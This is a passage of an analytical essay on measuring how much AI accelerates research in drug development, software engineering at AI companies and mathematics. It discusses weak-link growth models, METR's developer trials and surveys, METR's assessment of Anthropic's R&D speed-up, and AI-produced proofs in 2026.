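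It's less clear whether AI chooses drugs that are more likely to work. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs have done better than others in Phase I, which mostly tests safety, but may not keep that advantage in later trials. In Phases II and III, the most common reason for failure is that the drug doesn't work, which accounted for 56% of failures in a review cited by Schuhmacher and colleagues. Verge Genomics gave up on an AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS after an early trial. Too few AI drugs have reached late trials to say much yet, and the designs now being tested are several years old. Today's models could be much better at choosing drugs, but finding out will take years of trials.

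### The weakest link

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a related argument about whole economies, suggesting that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers, which can invert a matrix almost instantly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. People with a desktop computer now have access to 100 million times as many transistors as people did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive.

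Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into an equation. Total output Y depends on the output Y₁, Y₂ and so on of many different tasks:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, rather than between computing power and staff. If σ is below 1, the exponent inside the bracket is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum. Total output Y then depends only on the remaining tasks. If only one task had finite output, Y would equal that task's output.

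Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a given share of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − share))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, the outer exponent is 1 and the result is the same as Amdahl's law with an infinite s, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which tasks are even harder to substitute. They then suppose that AI takes over half of all labour, which is a third of the economy. The equation gives 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or an increase of 19%. (Their draft has 18%.)

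That increase seems absurdly small for infinite productivity at a third of everything. It is small partly because the calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining labour tasks and doubled the output of those tasks, the same equation would give an increase of 48%. The result is also very sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.75 instead of 0.3, output more than triples even if the displaced workers stay idle.

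Jones and Tonetti also simulated what happens as automation spreads and speeds up research. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Even with the same weak links, the model's forecasts for the middle of the century therefore vary greatly with the assumed pace of improvement. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% a year in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mostly because it assumes earlier automation.

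Weak links do not rule out explosive growth in this model, but they delay most of the gains until AI and robots can do nearly every task. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between them to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Superintelligence would by definition remove the cognitive bottlenecks, including the choice of which matrix to invert. Physical tasks and tasks that the law reserves for people could remain bottlenecks.

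### Ways around the slow steps

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of steps. The best replies to it involve changing that list, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers several.

Choosing better experiments is one way to save a lot of time, even if no experiment runs any faster. When experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it becomes worthwhile to put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning a single trial and analysing its results. A project that needs ten year-long experiments in a row takes ten years, but it takes four if better planning makes six of them unnecessary. The limit is how much researchers can work out in advance from the data they already have. That limit is still severe for drugs. Schuhmacher and colleagues list poorly predictive preclinical tests among the reasons that drugs fail.

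Simulation could remove other steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention materials science, robotics and pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. A good simulation of absorption would help to set doses, which is part of Phase I. Predicting whether a drug will slow lung scarring over a year is much harder, because nobody fully understands the disease. Simulations also depend on real measurements. AlphaFold could predict protein structures partly because biologists had spent decades determining them by experiment.

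Running experiments in parallel saves time but costs more. If each drug has a 12.8% chance of getting through its trials, testing 17 at the same time would give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. Patients would wait for one round of trials instead of several. But this assumes that the drugs fail independently. If all 17 rest on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will all fail, and the researchers will have spent 17 times as much to learn that the theory is wrong. There may also be too few patients for that many trials at once, especially for rare diseases.

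Robots could run many more experiments than people do. A laboratory that works around the clock has 168 hours in a week, about four times as many as a person with a 40-hour job, and a company can build more than one. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, using the results to choose the next experiments, and had cut the cost by 40%. These experiments were well suited to automation because each reaction takes hours and fits into a tiny well. Robots can't shorten a mouse study in the same way, because they can't speed up the mouse's biology.

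MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to begin by moving people into experimental work under AI direction, and to automate that work with robots later. That order seems sensible, but it means the physical side of research would start to grow much later than the thinking side. Their tenfold allowance for experiments and equipment makes sense for steps that more thinking can partly replace, but extra effort can't shorten a year-long trial. Such steps take a minimum time, which the idea production function doesn't include.

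### When an average is the right measure

The reply that matters most to the forecast is that overall progress is an average across fields, which is true only if the fields don't depend on each other.

Suppose research becomes 19 times as fast in mathematics and no faster in medicine. If the two fields are equally important, progress is ten times as fast on average. That is a reasonable summary of how much new knowledge the world gains, because the theorems are worth having even if no new drugs arrive. But a project that used to need a year of mathematics followed by a year of medical research now takes a year and 19 days, which is only 1.9 times as fast.

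An average therefore suits questions about the total amount of technological change, such as how many new inventions governments will have to deal with in a decade. It is the wrong measure for a particular cure, reactor or spacecraft, because each needs all of its parts. It is also wrong for a race between two technologies. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. A high average speed across biology would do little to protect people if viruses could be made and spread faster than vaccines.

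Economic averages can also understate change. Coey (2025) argues that slow growth in the whole economy can coexist with radical change in large parts of it and big improvements in living standards. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's essay, accepts that the effect on growth will probably be small for some time, but adds that better health from AI research could matter more to people than growth does. For example, a cheap pill that gave everyone ten more healthy years might hardly show up in economic output at first.

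### Amodei's compressed century of biology

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the best-known estimate that tries to account for these limits. It predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, counted from the arrival of "powerful AI". The term refers to millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can direct experiments as well as analyse data.

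Amodei asked how much a little more intelligence helps when other things are scarce, which economists would call the marginal returns to intelligence. The essay lists five things that could limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. Over time, intelligence can find ways around some of these limits, for example by inventing experiments that don't need live animals. Because of the limits, Amodei predicted roughly a tenfold speed-up and not a thousandfold one.

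The case for a tenfold speedup rests on a small number of discoveries. Amodei estimated that biology gets about one major new tool or technique a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these account for more than half of all progress. Many of them could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A delay like that comes mostly from a lack of ideas, and AI could supply them. This is a good argument about laboratory biology, but one example can't show how much of the field's history followed the same pattern.

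The argument is weaker for medicines, since the table above reaches a tenfold speed-up only at the pace of the Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei answered that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that very effective drugs would get through much faster. This is statistically sound to some extent, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug twice as effective needs a quarter as many. If rentosertib's trial needed 80 patients instead of 320, then at the same rate of recruitment it would finish in about a year and a half instead of three years.

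Even a very effective drug has to be tested on many people to detect rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 80 people has an 8% chance of including at least one case. Giving it to 3,000 people raises that to 95%. Regulators could approve very effective drugs after small trials and watch for harm afterwards, as they already do for some serious diseases, but patients and governments would have to accept more risk. They probably would for a fatal disease with no other treatment, but are much less likely to for a pill that healthy people take for decades to slow ageing.

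Nothing since 2024 has tested the estimate directly, because AI that can do almost everything biologists do does not yet exist, and opinion remains divided. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but also that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Rentosertib and GB-0895 don't show which view is right, since both entered Phase III under the existing rules. A better early test would be whether AI-chosen drugs start to pass Phase II much more often than the current rate of roughly one in three, because that would save years even if trials became no shorter.

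## Measured speed-up inside AI companies and in software work

Software work rarely has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and the engineers who build AI were among the first to use it heavily. If AI is already speeding up research, the effect should be large in software. Researchers have been trying to measure it since 2025. Most have measured task speed or uplift, which are easier to observe than how fast a whole company's AI improves.

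### Two trials with software developers

The most reliable method of measuring the speed-up is a randomised trial, in which chance decides when people may use AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but the developers thought it was making them faster. They misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points on average, which implies they believed it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

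Those tools are long out of date, but the developers' mistake still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results of both trials converted to speeds, where 1 means AI made no difference, with confidence intervals in brackets.

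| Trial | Time per task with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both of the later intervals include 1, so on their own they don't show that AI helped. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than the table's estimates. When METR reported the results in February 2026, it called them unreliable, mainly because a growing share of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. METR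 had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the results less reliable. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Leaving out the tasks best suited to AI could hide much of the speed-up. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI would make 40 of those hours go ten times as fast and the other 60 only 1.2 times as fast. With AI, the work would take 54 hours, a speed-up of about 1.9. If the developer kept the first 40 hours out of the trial, METR would measure a speed-up of 1.2. The real bias was probably smaller, since METR judged that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. But the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, and their results would have been the most useful for predicting what happens inside AI companies.

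### The human-only timeline drops out of view

METR directly observed how long developers take without AI, at least for small pieces of software, by forbidding it on some tasks. When developers won't do tasks without AI, nobody can observe this any more.

The observations also become harder to collect as AI improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company's AI model Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and nobody is going to spend four years checking that estimate. As with AlphaFold's protein structures, the estimate is also a poor measure of how much research has sped up, because Anthropic presents the fixes as work that people would not have done without AI.

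METR is considering other designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments. It could give all developers the same assigned tasks, which would stop them from withholding tasks but would no longer measure the work they choose for themselves. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. That would make recruitment even harder, because anyone who hates working without AI would risk having to do so for the entire experiment.

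Without a control group, researchers can ask people to estimate how much they would get done without AI, or compare today's output with output from before AI was useful. Such estimates are unreliable, as the early trial showed, and a company's output can change over two years for reasons other than AI.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

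The two answers can differ and both be correct. Imagine a researcher who has ten hours and an analysis that used to take all ten. AI cuts the analysis to five hours, and the researcher spends the other five building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 25 hours by hand. Together they would have taken 35 hours without AI, so the researcher is 3.5 times as fast. But if the dashboard is only worth as much as two hours of the old work, the output is worth 1.2 times as much as before. Value is closer to uplift as economists would define it, and METR considers it the better guide to how much AI contributes to AI research.

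Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate falls in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the trial studied different people.

There are other reasons to think that the answers are too high. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that the tools are of some use. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the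 salaries were estimated by an AI model, the answers varied widely, and employers, not workers, receive the value of the extra work.

Records of people's work with AI give higher speed-up figures for some tasks than their recollections do. METR analysed the records of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. They finished the tasks they gave it about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The researcher who did the analysis regards this as a soft upper limit on how much AI sped up their work overall, because people give AI the tasks it does well.

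Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool, and used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer working alone. The share of contributors' working days that produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. No engineer could do that much in a day without some kind of help, but Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

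### What Anthropic's staff reported

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most work, such as dashboards, that they did only because they had AI. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents probably didn't think hard about the question.

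METR had already criticized Anthropic's earlier surveys, which had fewer than 20 respondents. Anthropic used one of them in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found in its review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

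The March poll solved the problem of sample size, but it still relied on employees guessing what they would have done without AI, which is a more serious problem. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be better able to judge whether a team is producing more work that matters. No one has published such a survey from a leading AI company.

### From lines of code to uplift

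By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code's release in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. There is now so much new code that human review has become a bottleneck.

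Estimating uplift from code output requires an assumption about how coding combines with the rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate its researchers' uplift. As one step, he considered the case where the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, so that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, even infinitely fast coding could not raise code output much. A reader pointed out that an engineer who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output, because instant coding would free only that half for the rest of the job. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either the rest of the job is not a strict bottleneck or much of the code isn't needed.

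The equation that Jones and Tonetti use for weak links covers the cases in between. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, coding then became s times as fast, and they now divide their time in the most productive way. If σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and other work, then

uplift = ((1 + s^(σ−1)) / 2)^(1/(σ−1))

and the amount of code rises by a factor of s^σ × uplift^(1−σ). Setting that factor to 8 gives the table below, which is an illustration and not Kwa's own calculation.

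| σ | How much faster coding became | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 1,000-fold | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 2.8 |
| 2 | 5-fold | 2.9 |

Nobody knows the value of σ, but it hardly affects the uplift. The share of their time that engineers used to spend coding matters much more. With σ at 1, the uplift is 1.7 if coding took up a quarter of the job and 4.8 if it took up three quarters. The uplift also depends on whether the extra code is useful. If half of the lines added in 2026 contributed nothing, useful code rose only fourfold, and the uplift with σ at 1 falls from 2.8 to 2.

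Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One commenter on his post, describing product development, wrote that when code is easy to produce, a team can test many more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. If AI research works like that, eight times as much code could yield hardly any uplift. Anthropic reports something similar outside engineering, where employees working with its models now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Still, a failed test in research often has some value, because researchers learn what not to try next.

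### Tests of Claude's research ability

Anthropic also tests Claude on particular research tasks. In one test, it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples measure how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude works, so 52 is neither a task speed nor an uplift. Anthropic notes that the figure also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Comparing Claude with a person on the same code is more informative, and it shows that Claude is now far better than people at this sort of optimisation.

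Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether the AI or the human had the better idea. It rated the AI's idea better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

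Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so these results don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. In another 127 cases where the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% between models is evidence of progress, provided the judge isn't increasingly biased towards the style of newer Claude models.

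In the most ambitious test, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. That is roughly ten times the hours two people would work in a week, so the agents' advantage came partly from working in parallel. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

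A program or another model can score the results of all these tasks. Progress at the whole company also depends on everything around them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure that progress from outside. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff, working the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try unreleased models.

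METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgement was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, against the dates when most employees got access to them. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that this means Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

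The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate can fall anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic understated its earlier progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

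Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the data then no longer fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in the pace before or after. Data from public models alone could be explained that way.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other companies go faster, which is plausible. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that the benchmarks leave open. METR also disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without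 that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic's own numbers are close to METR's. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and calculated a speed-up by a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic also conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed a factor of 2 overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

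### Was AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If progress doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Applying the same share to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6. These figures are relative to 2024 and 2025, when researchers were already getting some help from AI, so they are not quite comparisons with a human-only timeline.

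The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's employees disagreed. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested reinforcement learning as one such cause. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from it as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that change. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a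 very similar one in late 2025. If AI were now also doubling the pace of research, one might expect the leading companies' rate of progress to have doubled twice, but it has not.

This is a strong objection to reading the benchmark trend as a measure of AI's contribution. It would also help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4. METR observes that the newest models continue the faster trend, but this doesn't answer the objection, because OpenAI's faster trend continued as well. METR may have good reasons for crediting AI with most of the present acceleration, but they are redacted. For outsiders, a better test of AI's contribution would be whether OpenAI's scores accelerate again as its own agents improve, because a new kind of training that OpenAI adopted in 2024 could not easily explain a second acceleration in 2026 or 2027.

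### How far uplift must exceed the rate of progress

If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must be getting much more than a twofold uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the rate of progress to the uplift. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Models improve because companies use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If methods contributed two thirds of past progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

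Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so that progress in methods is proportional to the square root of research labour when computing power for experiments is fixed. A 2.5- to threefold gain then requires about six to nine times as much labour. Cotra widens this range to four to nine to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up. Faster progress also makes ideas harder to find sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold and regards the figure as very uncertain.

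The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments are equally important. If labour had an exponent of two thirds instead of a half, four to five times as much labour would be enough. With an exponent of one third, it would take 16 to 27 times as much.

Anthropic's staff did report a speed-up of about the right size. In informal Slack polls in October, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. But they voted with emoji reactions, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR gave the polls little weight because people had not thought much about their answers. Gains in speed can also exceed gains in value, as METR's survey found. If the ratio between the survey's median gains in speed and value held at Anthropic, working 12 times as fast would mean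 producing roughly six to eight times the value.

The assessment bears on the dispute about computing power. Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate, in which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, is hard to reconcile with a company whose progress has nearly doubled mainly because of AI labour. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the result as evidence against strict bottlenecks but warns that a shortage of computing power could still set in later. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back yet. All of this assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so nostalgebraist's objection applies here too.

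### Time horizons are not multipliers

METR's time horizons have grown much faster than any of these estimates. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

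The measurements have become less precise as the horizons have grown, because METR has fewer very long tasks and has often had to estimate how long they take people. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Even so, Cotra's January 2026 median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year already looked much too low by early March.

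A horizon of 24 hours describes how difficult a task can be before the model fails half the time. The model might take ten minutes or ten hours over such a task, so the horizon does not mean that AI works 24 times as fast as a person, or that someone with AI gets 24 times as much done.

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a task that would take 24 hours by hand. Explaining the task and checking the result take four hours. The agent fails half the time, and the engineer then does the task by hand. The average time is 4 + 0.5 × 24 = 16 hours, a speed-up of 1.5 times. If a better model succeeds three quarters of the time, the average falls to 10 hours and the speed-up rises to 2.4. With a model that never fails, the speed-up would be 6, and the ability to handle longer tasks would not raise it further for this task. To gain more, the engineer would have to spend less time explaining and checking,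 or take on larger projects.

Horizons also cover only the tasks that METR can specify and score. The rest of the job limits the gain, as the experiments did for the biologist. This may be why the horizon grew about eightfold between March 2025 and March 2026, while the gain in value that METR's respondents reported rose by about half, from 1.3 to 2.

A longer time horizon widens the range of work that people can hand over to AI, and a large enough increase could also remove the need to check that work. The growth of time horizons is therefore good evidence that uplift will rise. Estimating by how much would require knowing what share of research consists of tasks of each length, and no company has published that.

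### How wide the ranges still are

The table gives the ranges that seem reasonable on this evidence. They are judgements, and the dates matter because the tools keep changing.

| Quantity | Who and when | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed | Software developers, late 2025 to early 2026 | About 1 to 13, depending on the task; the median self-estimate is 3 |
| Uplift | Technical workers, spring 2026 | 1 to 2 |
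| Uplift | Anthropic's researchers, spring 2026 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Uplift | Anthropic's researchers, October 2026 | 2 to 12 |
| Rate of AI progress, all causes | Anthropic, October 2026 | 1.3 to 3, with about 2 most likely |
| Rate of AI progress, AI's contribution | Anthropic, October 2026 | 1 to 2.6 |

The lower limit in the last row is 1 because reinforcement learning may explain most of the change in trend. That seems less likely than METR's reading, given how much of the research work Claude now does, but the public evidence doesn't rule it out. None of the figures applies to AI research everywhere, since the speed-up is presumably smaller at companies that use weaker models or use them less.

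Some of the missing data already exists. Anthropic could publish the measures of algorithmic progress that it removed from METR's assessment, perhaps after a delay long enough to make them useless to competitors. It could also let outsiders finish checking how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, a review it cancelled midway. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind granted the same access, researchers could see whether companies that rely more on AI are speeding up more. That would help to separate AI's contribution from that of new training methods that spread between companies.

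Better surveys would narrow the range for uplift. METR wants companies to ask about value instead of speed. It also hopes to repeat its own survey with the same people, which would show how their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 compares with what they report then. For that survey, it is considering taking AI tools away from some randomly chosen participants for a month to find out how much the tools are worth to them. A company that did this with whole research teams would have a control group again, but it would lose more output the higher the uplift was. Each team without AI would lose three quarters of a month's output at a fourfold uplift and nine tenths at a tenfold uplift.

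## Measured speed-up in mathematics and the sciences

Engineers at an AI company can only guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and they now do some work that nobody would have done otherwise. The speed-up is easier to measure in mathematics, because mathematicians identified the famous open problems long before AI could attempt them, and a computer can check many of the solutions. But the time people would have needed to solve these problems without AI is still a guess.

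### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Six months later Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, dates from 1859.

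The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

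On October 18 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply but only for a short time. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle around. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof a day later and announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

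Then on November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the table has a and b in its top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas have more terms, but they still differ only in their minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables. VP ≠ VNP means that there is no comparably fast way to calculate the permanent using addition and multiplication.

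In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives Anthropic's result as a lower limit on the number of operations for a table with n rows:

2^(k × (log n)^(4/3))

where k is some positive constant. This grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, adds that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that the best known method takes about 2^n operations, which is vastly more than either limit. So the conjecture is settled, but the true cost of the permanent isn't.

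Local smoothing had been open for 35 years and VP ≠ VNP for about 47. If a model needed a week for each, dividing the time each problem had been open by that week would give multipliers of about 1,800 and 2,450. *AI 2027* assigns a multiplier of 2,000 to superintelligence, so this division must be a faulty way to measure speed-up.

### Years open are not years still needed

The time people would have needed without AI is counted from when the AI starts work, not from when the problem was first posed. If mathematicians had a 2% chance each year of proving a conjecture, they would need another 50 years on average, whether it had been open for one year or 47. A long wait suggests that the yearly chance is low, but it doesn't show whether people would have solved the problem in 2030 or 2300.

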